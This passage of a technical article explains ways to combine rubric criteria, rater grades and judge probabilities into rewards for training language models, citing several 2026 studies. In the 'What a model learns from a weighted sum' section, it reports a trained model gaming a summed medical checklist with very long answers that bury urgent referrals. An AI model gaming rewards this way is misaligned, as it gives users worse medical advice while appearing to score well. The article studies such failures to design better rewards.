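| 800 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.55 |

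The 200-word answer scores highest under every rule, and the first four rules rank all five answers in the same order, but the gaps between the scores differ. Raters think the 800-word answer is far too long, yet it is only 0.20 behind the best answer under the mean, compared with 0.60 under the minimum.

### When a high grade makes up for a low one

The order changes too if a sixth answer gets 0.5 on both criteria:

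| Answer | Mean | Minimum | Product | Łukasiewicz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 words (0.10 and 1) | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Middling (0.5 and 0.5) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |

The mean is a compensatory rule, meaning that a high grade on one criterion makes up for a low grade on another. Full marks for completeness give the 800-word answer a higher mean than the middling one. The minimum is not compensatory, because raising the higher grade does not change the score.

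The product and the Łukasiewicz rule are partly compensatory. Neither can give a score above the lowest grade, so an answer that gets 0.10 for length scores at most 0.10, even if it is perfectly complete. Below that ceiling, a higher grade on one criterion can make up for a lower grade on another. Under the Łukasiewicz rule, grades of 0.9 and 0.6 give the same score as two grades of 0.75. The middling answer gets 0 under this rule because its two medium faults add up. A gate prevents compensation only when the grade on the essential criterion is below the cutoff. The completeness gate doesn't apply to length, so the 800-word answer still scores higher than the middling one.

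Changing the weights doesn't solve the problem, because no pair of weights puts the middling answer above both the 800-word answer and the 50-word one. For it to beat the 800-word answer, length must have more than 5/9 of the total weight. For it to beat the 50-word answer, which has the opposite fault, length must have less than 3/8.

The number of criteria also matters. If a response gets 0.9 on each of ten criteria, its mean and minimum are both 0.9, but its product is 0.35. The Łukasiewicz rule subtracts ten shortfalls of 0.1 from 1 and gives 0. Overlapping criteria have a similar effect. If a rubric includes both "not too verbose" and "concise", and a reply gets 0.7 for each, the minimum stays at 0.7, but the product drops to 0.49 and the Łukasiewicz score to 0.4, because both rules penalise the same fault twice. Under the mean, the overlap doubles the weight of length.

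The minimum ignores every grade except the worst, so a reply with grades of 0.2 and 0.3 scores the same as one with 0.2 and 1. It also requires grades to be comparable across criteria, so that 0.4 for length is worse than 0.5 for caution. The mean requires the gaps between grades to be comparable too, so the minimum is easier to defend if raters share anchors but their gaps are unreliable.

Engineers have used the minimum for vague goals outside language models. Morse, Araiza-Illan and colleagues (2017), in *A Fuzzy Approach to Qualification in Design Exploration for Autonomous Robots*, compared designs for a home-care robot that should move slowly enough to avoid harmful collisions, reach its user quickly, and let its battery run fairly low before recharging. They drew a membership function for each requirement and scored 540 combinations of limits on speed, time and battery by the lowest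 of the three grades, so arriving sooner couldn't make up for moving dangerously fast. They also calculated the probability that the robot would reach its user at all under each design. Their method picks the highest-scoring design among those that reach a required probability, which amounts to a gate followed by a minimum.

### Do people combine vague judgements by taking the lowest?

One argument for a rule is that it matches how people use the word "and". *An Empirical Comparison of Semantics for Quantified Vague Sentences* (Cremers and Kalvelyte, 2024) compared people's judgements with three of the rules, which logicians call Gödel logic (the minimum), product logic and Łukasiewicz logic.

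The researchers recruited 295 people online and excluded 13, mostly because they got clear cases backwards. Each person saw eight items and their measurements, such as eight students and their heights, and used sliders to show how well a word such as "tall" applied to each one. They then rated four sentences about some of the same items. The sentences used "two", "three", "some", "all" or "none", or named two or three items, as in "Students A and B are tall".

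This design let the researchers predict each person's rating of a sentence from that person's own sliders. If someone gave student A 0.8 and student B 0.6, the predictions for "A and B are tall" were 0.6 under the minimum, 0.48 under the product and 0.4 under the Łukasiewicz rule. The researchers compared predictions with ratings only in borderline cases, since the three rules barely differ in clear cases. The minimum fitted best overall. On some kinds of sentence, including those that named three items, the other two rules did worse than a baseline that predicted 0.5 every time. On sentences that named two items, all three rules did equally well.

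This does not carry over very far to combining criteria, because the sentences applied one vague word to several things, whereas a rubric applies several vague criteria to one response. Cremers and Kalvelyte explain why that difference could matter. Suppose "tall" has a single threshold that nobody knows. If A is taller than B, A passes every threshold that B passes, so the chance that both are tall is the chance that B is, which is the minimum of their two chances. "Ann is tall and rich" involves two unrelated thresholds, so the chance that she passes both is the product of the chances that she passes each. The researchers leave testing such sentences to future work. They also cite a 2021 study by Igor Douven, which found that no fuzzy "and" predicts well how far something counts as a "blue vase" from how blue it is and how much of a vase it is.

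The same reasoning helps when a grade means the share of people who would say yes. Suppose 70 people in 100 accept the length of the 200-word answer and 80 accept its completeness. The number who accept both depends on how far the two groups overlap:

- At most 70, if everyone who accepts the length also accepts the completeness (the minimum)
- 56, if the two opinions are unrelated (the product)
- At least 50, if the groups overlap as little as possible (the Łukasiewicz rule)

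The developer doesn't have to guess where the answer lies if the same people judged both criteria, because then they can count.

Even a perfect description of how people use "and" wouldn't be enough to choose which rule to train on, because a training reward also has to keep tracking the intended behaviour once a model has learned to maximize it.

### What a model learns from a weighted sum

Rubric-based training usually combines scores with a weighted sum or weighted mean, which *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) describes as the default. The paper identifies a problem separate from compensation, which is that equal weights don't guarantee equal influence. As an invented example, suppose a judge gives 0.95 to answers that name a cleaning method and 0.05 to those that don't, but gives 0.6 to answers of a good length and 0.4 to rambling ones. With equal weights, naming a method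 counts four and a half times as much as length. The paper's remedy is to adjust each score before adding them.

A sum can also reward a step that is useless without an earlier one. If an answer about a carpet recommends a product that would bleach the wool, clear instructions for applying it are useless, but they still add to the total. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) addresses this by building a graph of which criteria depend on which and using it to adjust the judge's scores before combining them.

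The most detailed evidence is on compensation. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports training Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on medical questions with checklists that often had 20 to 30 criteria. A judge answered yes or no for each criterion, and the reward was the weighted sum of the answers. The researchers then measured coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations. Coverage is how well a response meets the criteria written for that case, which are similar to those used in training. Appropriateness is how well it meets criteria that doctors agreed on and that the model never trained on, such as stating an emergency referral clearly.

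Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1, but appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The trained model replied to the message "My baby has a fever" with about 10,900 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for the case. One was that the reply shouldn't bury the referral in verbose text.

When criteria are summed, the points for meeting one don't depend on how hard it is to meet. A reminder to stay hydrated can add as much to the score as the correct decision about whether the patient needs urgent care, and the reminder is much easier to write. The researchers checked this before training by editing the model's answers to 300 cases and recording how the reward changed. Rewording an answer without changing its meaning changed the reward by about 1 point. Naming a relevant item without discussing it added 7.3 points, while deleting the key advice removed only 0.9. A model could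 therefore leave out the key advice, mention one more item and get a higher reward.

The proposed solution is to put the criteria into groups that must hold together. Each group carries the combined weight of its members, and the model earns that weight only if it meets every criterion in the group. This changes what a single criterion is worth. If the criteria hold independently of each other, the expected gain from meeting one of them for certain, compared with never meeting it, is:

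gain = (the group's share of the total weight) × (the probability that all the other criteria in the group hold)

In an invented example, a group of three criteria carries 0.3 of the total weight, which the model earns only if it meets all three. If it meets the first two independently with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2, meeting the third adds 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.03 to the expected score. If those probabilities are both 0.9, meeting the third adds about 0.24. If the three criteria were instead given equal weights and summed, meeting the third would add 0.1 in both cases. Grouping therefore means that meeting an easy criterion adds almost nothing until the model can also meet the harder ones in its group.

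The full method, called ProRubric, also has a language model rewrite each group as a short description that ends with a failure clause, such as one about delaying urgent care. If the clause applies, the group earns nothing. The researchers trained several versions to separate the effects, with three training runs for each:

| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
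| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, with critical criteria counting three times as much | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum, with half the maximum length | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall score for the whole checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric with four levels of credit for each group | 36.3 | 35.1 |

Tripling the weight of the critical criteria didn't help, which fits the arithmetic of the carpet answers. Shorter answers didn't help much either. Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness and slightly increased coverage.

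The table gives no reason to require all-or-nothing groups. Four levels of credit did about as well as two, and so did a judge that read the whole list and gave one score from 1 to 10. None of the successful versions scores each criterion alone and adds up the results. The table also doesn't show whether the minimum, the product or the Łukasiewicz rule is best for combining partial grades. The three rules give identical scores when every judgement is 0 or 1, and in the four-level version the judge graded each group as a whole.

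All the models trained with these rewards scored below the untrained model's 54.1 for appropriateness. Part of the reason is that the reward still adds the groups' scores together, so a model can make up for failing one group by meeting another. ProRubric's answers averaged 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 before training. The untrained model's lead is partly due to its conservative answers, which missed most of the case-specific criteria. When two judges compared answers without a rubric, one mostly preferred ProRubric's and the other mostly preferred the untrained model's. All these scores come from language models. The main judge agreed with individual doctors slightly less than the doctors agreed with one another (0.62 against 0.65, where 1 is perfect).

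Other subjects gave different results. Under the weighted sum, appropriateness fell by 11.2 points in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. The science criteria asked for things like a full derivation, which a model can't satisfy just by mentioning a term. Grouping those criteria word for word recovered at most 3.2 points, compared with 7.5 for ProRubric. A developer can check whether a rubric has the medical problem with fairly little effort by making the same edits to a few hundred answers. If adding a bare mention raises the score more than deleting the main advice lowers it, a plain sum is a bad idea.

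### Gates for essential criteria

Grouping treats all the criteria in a group as equally necessary. A gate lets the developer name the few that really are essential and leave the rest in a weighted sum. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, used one to train a model that answers questions about images. Each criterion is either essential or additional. A program checks answers that have an exact target, such as a time or a number, and a judge gives 0, 0.5 or 1 for the rest. The reward is the weighted sum of the grades, except that it drops to 0 in two cases:

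- At least one essential criterion has a grade below 0.5.
- At least two essential criteria have grades from 0.5 up to, but not including, 1.

In an invented example, the essential criteria for the carpet question might be that the method removes the stain and that it doesn't damage the carpet, each with a weight of 0.4. An additional criterion, with a weight of 0.2, might be that the answer explains why each step works.

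| Removes the stain | Safe for the carpet | Explains the steps | Weighted sum | After the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |

The gate catches the answer that would ruin the carpet, however good its explanation is. Above the cutoff, a high score on one criterion can still make up for a low score on another. In the second row, a good explanation makes up for a half-safe method, and the answer ties with one that is completely safe.

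Yu and colleagues also stretch the grades before applying the gate, because answers to the same question often get nearly identical grades. The model writes eight answers to each question, and a formula spreads their grades on each criterion over a wider range, so whether an answer passes can depend on the other seven. Suppose the formula's threshold is 0.5 and an answer has a raw grade of 0.6 on an essential criterion. If the eight grades run from 0.4 to 1, the stretched grade is 0.33 and the answer fails. If they run from 0.6 to 1, it is 0.5 and the answer can pass. This may be acceptable for ranking answers, but it would be a strange way to apply a fixed safety standard.

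Yu and colleagues' whole method did better than training on whether the final answer was correct. With three different sets of training questions, it averaged 77.7, 78.1 and 78.2 over 15 benchmarks, compared with 76.4, 76.4 and 77.4 for training on correctness. The model averaged 73.5 before training. The two methods differed in the rubrics, the checking programs and the stretching as well as the gate, and Yu and colleagues didn't report a version with only the gate removed, so the results don't show how much of the gain came from the gate.

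ProRubric's failure clauses come closer to a separate test, since each works like a gate on one group. With these clauses, editing an answer to recommend a needless high-risk test lowered its reward by 5.8 points. Under the weighted sum, the same edit raised the reward by 0.3 because no criterion penalized it. But training without most of the clauses lowered appropriateness only from 36.8 to 34.5, which is about as much as results varied between separate training runs.

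A gate can also apply to only part of a score. *RUBAS* (2026), a method for training AI agents to use tools safely, takes a weighted mean of the criteria within each of several dimensions, then a weighted mean across the dimensions. If an agent violates a strict criterion, that criterion's dimension gets a penalty score. High scores in other dimensions can still partly offset the penalty, depending on its size and the weights.

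Gates work best on criteria with few borderline cases, such as "doesn't tell the user to mix bleach with ammonia". With a vague criterion, a tiny change in a grade can decide the whole score. For example, the 100-word carpet answer got exactly 0.5 for completeness, and if that grade had been 0.49, its score would have dropped from 0.71 to 0.

### Should people or criteria come first?

With several raters as well as several criteria, the developer has to combine in two directions, and the order can change the result. Suppose three raters judge one answer by yes or no:

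| | Not too verbose | Complete enough | Meets both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Rater 2 | yes | no | no |
| Rater 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

For each criterion, a majority of raters says the answer meets it, but a majority also says it doesn't meet both. Two thirds of the raters accept each criterion, and only one third accept both, which is the smallest overlap possible. Each rater is consistent, and the conflict comes entirely from the voting. Theorists of group decisions call this the discursive dilemma.

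Grades don't remove the conflict:

| | Not too verbose | Complete enough | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Rater 2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Rater 3 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Mean | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.27 |

The answer gets 0.53 if the developer averages the raters first and then takes the minimum, but 0.27 if the developer takes each rater's minimum first and then averages. The higher score makes the answer look mediocre on both criteria, even though two of the three raters think it has a serious fault. With the minimum, averaging the raters first never gives a lower score, and it gives a higher one whenever raters disagree about which criterion is weakest. The product has the same problem here, giving 0.28 if the developer averages the raters first and 0.18 if the developer multiplies each rater's scores first.

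Plain averaging removes the conflict. The raters' means are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5, which average 0.53, and the means for the two criteria also average 0.53. The order of averaging doesn't matter as long as every rater grades every criterion and the weights stay the same. But the mean is compensatory, so a developer who uses it must accept that completeness can make up for verbosity.

In *Many-valued judgment aggregation*, Duddy and Piggins (2013) consider two requirements for a group's graded judgements. The group's grade for a conclusion should be at least as high as the grade the combining rule gives for the statements that imply it, and no single rater should have a veto. They prove that, under standard assumptions, a group can meet both requirements only if the combining rule has a zero divisor, meaning that some pair of grades above 0 combines to exactly 0. The Łukasiewicz rule has one, since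 two grades of 0.5 combine to 0, but the minimum and the product don't.

In the table, if the group takes the lowest grade in each column, the results are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. These grades are consistent under the minimum rule, but any one rater can pull them down. Under the Łukasiewicz rule, ordinary averaging gives consistent results. The three raters' combined scores of 0.2, 0 and 0 average 0.07, and combining the two averages of 0.53 also gives 0.07.

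That match isn't guaranteed, because the theorem only sets a lower limit on the group's grade. If one rater gives 1 and 0.8 and another gives 0.2 and 0.2, averaging the raters' grades on each criterion before combining them gives 0.1, while combining each rater's grades before averaging gives 0.4. The Łukasiewicz rule is also very harsh on a response with many small faults, so a developer with a 20-item rubric would probably not want it. Uhl (2023), in *Fuzzy Logic Based Judgment Aggregation*, found similarly mixed results for a logic that uses the minimum for "and". Consistent group judgements are possible for certain kinds of questions and patterns of opinion, but under more general conditions, some patterns always lead to inconsistency.

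The right order depends on why the raters differ. If repeated ratings show that the spread is mostly noise, the developer should average the raters' scores on each criterion first. Suppose an answer deserves 0.6 on both criteria, but one careless rater gives it 0.8 and 0.4 and another gives it 0.4 and 0.8. Averaging first recovers 0.6, while taking each rater's minimum first gives 0.4, because the minimum keeps only the score that was too low.

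If the raters really have different standards, it is better to combine each person's scores across the criteria before averaging across raters. A user reads the whole answer and is unhappy if any part fails them, so the average of 0.27 describes the three raters' experience better than 0.53 does. This works only if the same people grade every criterion. To save time, some projects have one team grade length and another grade completeness, which leaves no rater with scores on both criteria to combine later.

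## Using grades as a training signal

Projects that collect graded judgements from raters often discard most of the detail before training a reward model. Kagrecha and colleagues describe five well-known examples: OpenAI's work on summaries, its web-browsing model WebGPT, Anthropic's helpful and harmless assistant, and Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3. In all five, raters compared two responses and marked how much better one was on a scale of several points. The developers then kept only which response won, except that WebGPT's developers also kept ties.

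To train a reward model, developers lower a loss, a number that measures how far its predictions are from the data. Let Δ be the reward of the first response minus the reward of the second, so that sigmoid(Δ) is the predicted probability that a rater prefers the first. All five projects used a loss of this form, with natural logarithms:

loss = −p × log(sigmoid(Δ)) − (1 − p) × log(1 − sigmoid(Δ))

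The target *p* summarises the raters' answers. WebGPT's developers counted each tie as half a win:

p = (raters who prefer the first + half of those who see no difference) / all raters

The other four projects left ties out:

p = raters who prefer the first / raters who prefer either one

This second version can also leave out weak preferences, by counting only answers above some strength. If no answers are left, the pair has no effect on training. Here are invented answers from five raters, on a scale from −3 (the second response is much better) to 3 (the first is much better):

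| Answers | Ties as half | Ties left out | Only answers stronger than 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 3, 2, −1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, −1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | pair not used |
| 3, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |

The loss is lowest when sigmoid(Δ) equals *p*. With a target of 0.8, the best gap in reward is log(0.8 / 0.2), or about 1.39. The first two pairs therefore get the same gap, although four raters found a large difference in one and a slight difference in the other. With a target of 1, there is no best gap, because every increase lowers the loss. This case is common. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) point out in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that real data sets typically contain a single comparison for each pair, so the target is 0 or 1.

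A reward model can recover some of the missing information about preference strength from other pairs. If people disagree more often about similar responses than about very different ones, the model can learn smaller score gaps for similar responses. But this works only if disagreement is a good guide to preference strength.

### Predicting the grade directly

If raters graded each reply separately, the reward model can predict the mean grade *g*. The usual loss is the squared error:

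loss = (r − g)²

The 200-word carpet answer had a mean grade of 0.70 for "not too verbose". A predicted reward of 0.60 gives a squared-error loss of 0.01, and a prediction of 0.40 gives 0.09. Unlike a reward learned from comparisons, a reward learned from grades keeps the two reference points of the grading scale, so a reward near 1 means that the reply fully meets the criterion.

Training with squared error treats grades as an interval scale, because a mistake of 0.1 counts the same anywhere between 0 and 1. It also treats 0.7 as meaning the same thing for every rater and every request. The prediction that minimises squared error is the mean grade, so raters who are split between high and low grades can produce the same target as raters who all give middling ones.

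### Comparisons that keep their strength

For comparisons, *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes three existing ways to keep the strength of a preference. Its example scale has the levels "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" and "negligibly better".

Soft labels put a different target *p* into the loss for each level, such as 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65. The loss is then lowest at reward gaps of 2.94, 1.73, 1.10 and 0.62, so stronger preferences lead to larger gaps and each gap has a limit. This method assumes that the strength of a preference can stand in for the probability of winning, which confuses how much better raters find a reply with how many of them prefer it. If every rater finds one reply slightly better, its label is 0.75 even though 100 percent of raters prefer it.

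The second method, which Meta's researchers tried for Llama 2 in 2023, subtracts a margin *m* from the gap:

loss = −log(sigmoid(Δ − m))

"Llama 2: Open Foundation and Fine-Tuned Chat Models" tests margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for four levels of preference, from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better". If the gap in reward between two responses is 2, the loss is 0.13 for a "negligibly better" pair and 1.31 for a "significantly better" one, so training pushes more strongly to widen the second gap. The developer has to decide how many units of reward each level is worth. A margin also doesn't limit how large the gap can grow, so a "negligibly better" response can still end up with a far higher reward.

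HelpSteer2 took a third approach and multiplied the ordinary loss by 3, 2 or 1 according to the strength of the preference. This has the same effect as including the strongest pairs three times in the data. It assumes that a strong preference deserves three times the weight of a weak one, but doesn't specify how large the gap between the two responses' scores should be.

Afsharrad and colleagues object that none of these methods comes from a model of how people choose a level. The developer picks the numbers by hand and has to pick again whenever the levels change. Their alternative is ordinal regression, an established statistical method for ordered categories. It places thresholds along the range of possible gaps, and training learns the thresholds together with the rewards. For a level whose lower threshold is *a* and upper threshold is *b*:

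P(rater chooses this level) = sigmoid(b − Δ) − sigmoid(a − Δ)

The loss is −log of the probability of the level the rater chose. In an invented example, the rater chooses "slightly better", which lies between thresholds of 0.5 and 2.5. If the gap is 1.5, the probability of "slightly better" is 0.73 − 0.27 = 0.46, and the loss is 0.77. If the gap is 4, the probability drops to 0.15 and the loss rises to 1.88, because a stronger rating is now more likely.

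This table shows the loss for a "slightly better" pair at three gaps in reward. The numbers are comparable only within a row:

| Method | Gap of 0.5 | Gap of 1.5 | Gap of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the winner (p = 1) | 0.47 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Margin of 1 | 0.97 | 0.47 | 0.05 |
| Soft label of 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 1.02 |
| Ordinal, thresholds at 0.5 and 2.5 | 0.97 | 0.77 | 1.88 |

The first two methods give the lowest loss to the largest gap, but under the other two, a gap of 4 is too large for a slight preference. When the reward model is used to train a policy, an inflated gap makes a trivial improvement look as valuable as an important one.

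Ordinal regression assumes less about the scale than the other methods. The levels must be in order, but the steps between them can differ in size. But it assumes that all raters share the same thresholds, so Dana's strict use of the scale would still cause errors. Afsharrad and colleagues also prove that the thresholds and rewards can grow without limit if the model fits the data perfectly, so training needs an extra penalty to keep them small.

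They report results that match or beat the three older methods on benchmarks covering chat, reasoning and safety. Their models also predicted the strength of new comparisons to within one level about 85 percent of the time, though that is a fairly loose measure. The comparison with the older methods is mainly evidence about how to use graded answers, and weaker evidence of how much graded answers improve on binary ones.

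The same formula works for replies that raters graded separately. The reply's own reward replaces Δ, and the thresholds divide the five points of a rating scale. The thresholds then show where each anchor lies, which comparisons alone can't do.

### Predicting how people's grades are spread

A reward model can also predict the whole distribution of grades, for example by giving a probability for each point on a five-point scale. The developer then calculates the reward from that distribution in whichever way suits the goal.

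The loss must account for the order of the grades. Suppose everyone gives a reply the top grade on a three-point scale. One model puts 99 percent of its prediction on the middle grade, another puts 99 percent on the bottom grade, and both put 0.5 percent on the top. An ordinary log loss is 5.30 for both, although the first model is much closer. Kagrecha and colleagues avoid this by applying the log loss to cumulative shares, which here are the share of grades at the bottom and the share at or below the middle. Their loss, averaged over these two shares, is 2.65 for the first model and 4.95 for the second. It uses only the order of the grades, so the grades don't need to be equally spaced.

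Comparisons can also train a model to predict a distribution. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) proves that the Bradley-Terry formula is a special case of this approach, in which the spread of opinion has a fixed shape and size. If the size can vary, a response that leads by 1 in reward might have a 73 percent chance of winning for one request and 62 percent for another where opinion is more spread out. *MixDPO* (2026) similarly criticises methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, such as direct preference optimization (DPO), for using one sensitivity setting for all examples, which treats every preference as equally decisive.

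### Putting a price on an improvement

Whitfill and Slocum argue that developers need to know how much each improvement matters, as well as which response is better. Suppose one model corrects a dangerous medical error, while another slightly improves the style of answers to two other requests. The second model wins two of the three comparisons. But if the medical correction is worth 100 and each style change is worth 0.2, the first model is far better.

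No training method that knows only which response won can always choose the model the developer would prefer, however many comparisons it has. The proof of this concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show how often such methods go wrong. But training does involve trade-offs between prompts. In one DPO run, 27 percent of the tracked prompts had a higher loss than at the start, even though the overall loss fell.

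Their solution is to ask raters how much they would pay to replace response *a* with response *b*. With *w* for that amount, the reward model's loss is:

loss = (r(b) − r(a) − w)²

If a rater would pay 5 and the model predicts a gap of 3, the loss is 4. Whitfill and Slocum chose money because 5 dollars is worth five times as much as 1 dollar, while a rating of 5 isn't five times as good as a rating of 1. They divide each person's amounts by that person's standard deviation to make them comparable across people. This removes differences in how freely people spend imaginary money, but also any real difference in how much they care.

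Five people gave more than 25,000 such prices, and reported that each one took roughly 6 to 10 percent longer than just picking a winner. On new pairs, a model trained on the prices had a squared error 56 percent smaller than one trained on the winners. That test favours the first model because it was trained on prices, whereas rewards learned from winners have arbitrary units. Whitfill and Slocum also report higher scores on benchmarks such as Arena-Hard, which is better evidence that the prices improve training. Nobody had to pay, so the amounts may differ from what people would really spend.

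A grade measures how well a reply meets a criterion, while a price measures how much people would pay to improve the reply, so prices don't replace grades. A 500-word answer about the first moon landing might get 0.1 for "not too verbose", yet few people would pay much to have it shortened. Medical advice that gets 0.7 for caution may be well worth improving. Prices could therefore help to set the weights of criteria. If caution in the medical reply has a weight of 10 and length in the moon reply has a weight of 1, raising the grade for caution from 0.7 to 0.9 adds 2 to the total. Raising the grade for length from 0.1 to 0.9 adds only 0.8.

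### Getting a grade from a judge's probabilities

When a language-model judge rates a reply, it calculates a probability for every possible next piece of text and then outputs one. Suppose a judge on a five-point scale gives these probabilities:

| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

The most likely output is 4. The expected rating is the sum of each rating multiplied by its probability, which is 0.10 + 0.75 + 2.40 + 0.50 = 3.75. Subtracting 1 and dividing by 4 gives a grade of about 0.69. Another reply might have a probability of 0.9 for a rating of 4 and 0.1 for a rating of 5. Its expected rating would be higher, at 4.1, even though the judge would most likely output a 4 for both replies.

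For a yes-or-no question, the developer can use the probability of "yes". If other outputs are possible, it helps to consider only the two answers:

grade = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

With probabilities of 0.6 for "yes" and 0.2 for "no", the grade is 0.75. Judges can also compare two replies. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) lists three ways to obtain a soft preference from a judge: repeat the question and average the verdicts, ask for a number, or use the probabilities of the two verdicts. This preference can serve as *p* in the comparison loss.

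One reason to use probabilities is that whole-number ratings are unstable and often tie. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, had 12 judges rate the same responses ten times each. Even the most consistent judges gave their most common rating only 70 to 80 percent of the time. In another test, Llama 3 70B judged pairs of responses on a five-point scale. It gave the response GPT-4 had preferred a higher rating in 50.1 percent of pairs and gave both responses the same rating in 42.5 percent.

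Expected ratings were usually better than whole-number ratings at picking the preferred response. With the judge Phi-4, average accuracy over ten benchmarks rose from 0.74 with ten-point whole-number ratings to 0.80 with expected ratings. With Qwen3 14B, however, accuracy fell from 0.74 to 0.64, so a developer needs to test the method on each judge.

Ordering replies correctly is easier than measuring how far apart they are. On FLASK, a benchmark with human ratings of single responses, Phi-4's expected ratings correlated at 0.50 with people's ratings, compared with 0.54 for its whole-number ratings and 0.37 for its probability of "yes". Girrbach and colleagues found that these probabilities are usually close to 0 or 1. They may still show which of two replies is better, but few fall in the middle of the scale, where borderline replies belong.

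### Do soft scores train better models?

In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, with rewards from different judges. Each judge read a response and its whole rubric and gave one overall rating. The researchers then tested the trained models on HealthBench.

To combine two judges, they gave each one's expected rating a weight based on how concentrated its probabilities were:

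weight = 1 / (1 + variance of the judge's ratings)

Suppose one judge puts all its probability on a rating of 4, and another splits its probability equally between 2 and 4. Their expected ratings are 4 and 3, and their variances are 0 and 1, so the weights are 1 and 0.5. The combined rating is 3.67, compared with a plain average of 3.5. Liu and colleagues divided the combined rating by 5 to get the reward.

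They also excluded responses on which the judges strongly disagreed. On the medical questions, the cutoff was a difference of 1.2 points on the five-point scale. The training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares responses to the same request, here in groups of eight, and makes those with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. Giving an excluded response the average reward of the rest of its group therefore removes its influence.

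| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 0.257 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.338 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.339 |
| Both, soft ratings | 0.330 |
| Both, whole-number ratings, strong disagreements excluded | 0.295 |
| Both, soft ratings, strong disagreements excluded | 0.364 |

Soft ratings alone scored slightly lower than either judge on its own. Excluding disagreements while keeping whole-number ratings scored lower still. Combining the two changes gave the highest score, 0.364, compared with 0.339 for the best single judge. With a different pair, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a plain average of whole-number ratings scored 0.307, and excluding disagreements raised it to 0.347. So excluding disagreements can help without soft ratings for some pairs of judges.

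The size of the gain is uncertain. Liu and colleagues estimated the uncertainty of the HealthBench scores by resampling the test questions, which doesn't show how much the scores would vary between training runs. When they tried several cutoffs on 1,000 HealthBench questions, excluding 2 percent of responses lowered the score from 0.314 to 0.273, while excluding 5 percent raised it to 0.330. This uneven pattern could partly reflect chance. Choosing the cutoff on questions from the test benchmark may also have inflated the final score. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the combined method scored 0.412 and the best single judge 0.406, a difference that wasn't statistically significant over five training runs.

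Excluding responses that judges disagree on may be risky when the goal is vague. A response that both judges rate 3 stays in the training data, but one that they rate 2 and 4 is left out, even if both ratings are reasonable. Liu and colleagues warn that this can also remove a response when one judge has correctly noticed a safety problem that the other missed.

In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used soft scores for individual criteria. They trained a probe, a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activity as input, to predict whether GPT-4o would grade a response as meeting a criterion. The reward was the weighted sum of the probe's probabilities.

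In a model with 1.7 billion parameters, the probe agreed with GPT-4o on science criteria far more than the model's written yes-or-no answers did (0.835 versus 0.443, where 1 is perfect agreement). Used as a reward, the probe raised a policy's rubric score from 0.232 to 0.643. A judge with 8 billion parameters that wrote yes-or-no verdicts raised it to 0.594 and took 10.7 times as much judging time.

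That result doesn't show how much the soft scores helped. The two judges differed in size and method, and only the probe had trained on GPT-4o's labels. GPT-4o also produced the final scores, so the probe had an advantage. A fairer test would train one policy on the probe's probabilities and another on the same probabilities rounded to 0 or 1.

Comparing probes of different sizes gives a better hint about grades. Larger probes matched GPT-4o's labels more closely, but the policies they trained scored lower:

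| Size of the probe's model | Agreement with GPT-4o | Trained policy's score |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 0.835 | 0.643 |
| 4 billion | 0.851 | 0.588 |
| 8 billion | 0.864 | 0.506 |

Xie and colleagues suggest that the larger probes gave more rewards at the extremes. GRPO learns from differences within a group, so it learns little about a criterion if all eight responses score 0.99 on it. A judge can therefore be accurate about yes-or-no labels and still be a poor source of training rewards.

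### A judge's confidence is not a borderline judgement

It is tempting to read a 0.7 probability of "yes" as a grade of 0.7, but a judge's probabilities can be spread out for reasons unrelated to vagueness. It may not know the correct dose of a medicine, or it may have found the instructions confusing. And a judge can be almost certain about a reply that people find borderline. In this invented example, the judge puts four chicken replies in the right order but gives almost no information about degree:

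| Words | People's mean grade | Judge's probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
| 120 | 0.7 | 0.98 |
| 160 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| 200 | 0.3 | 0.04 |

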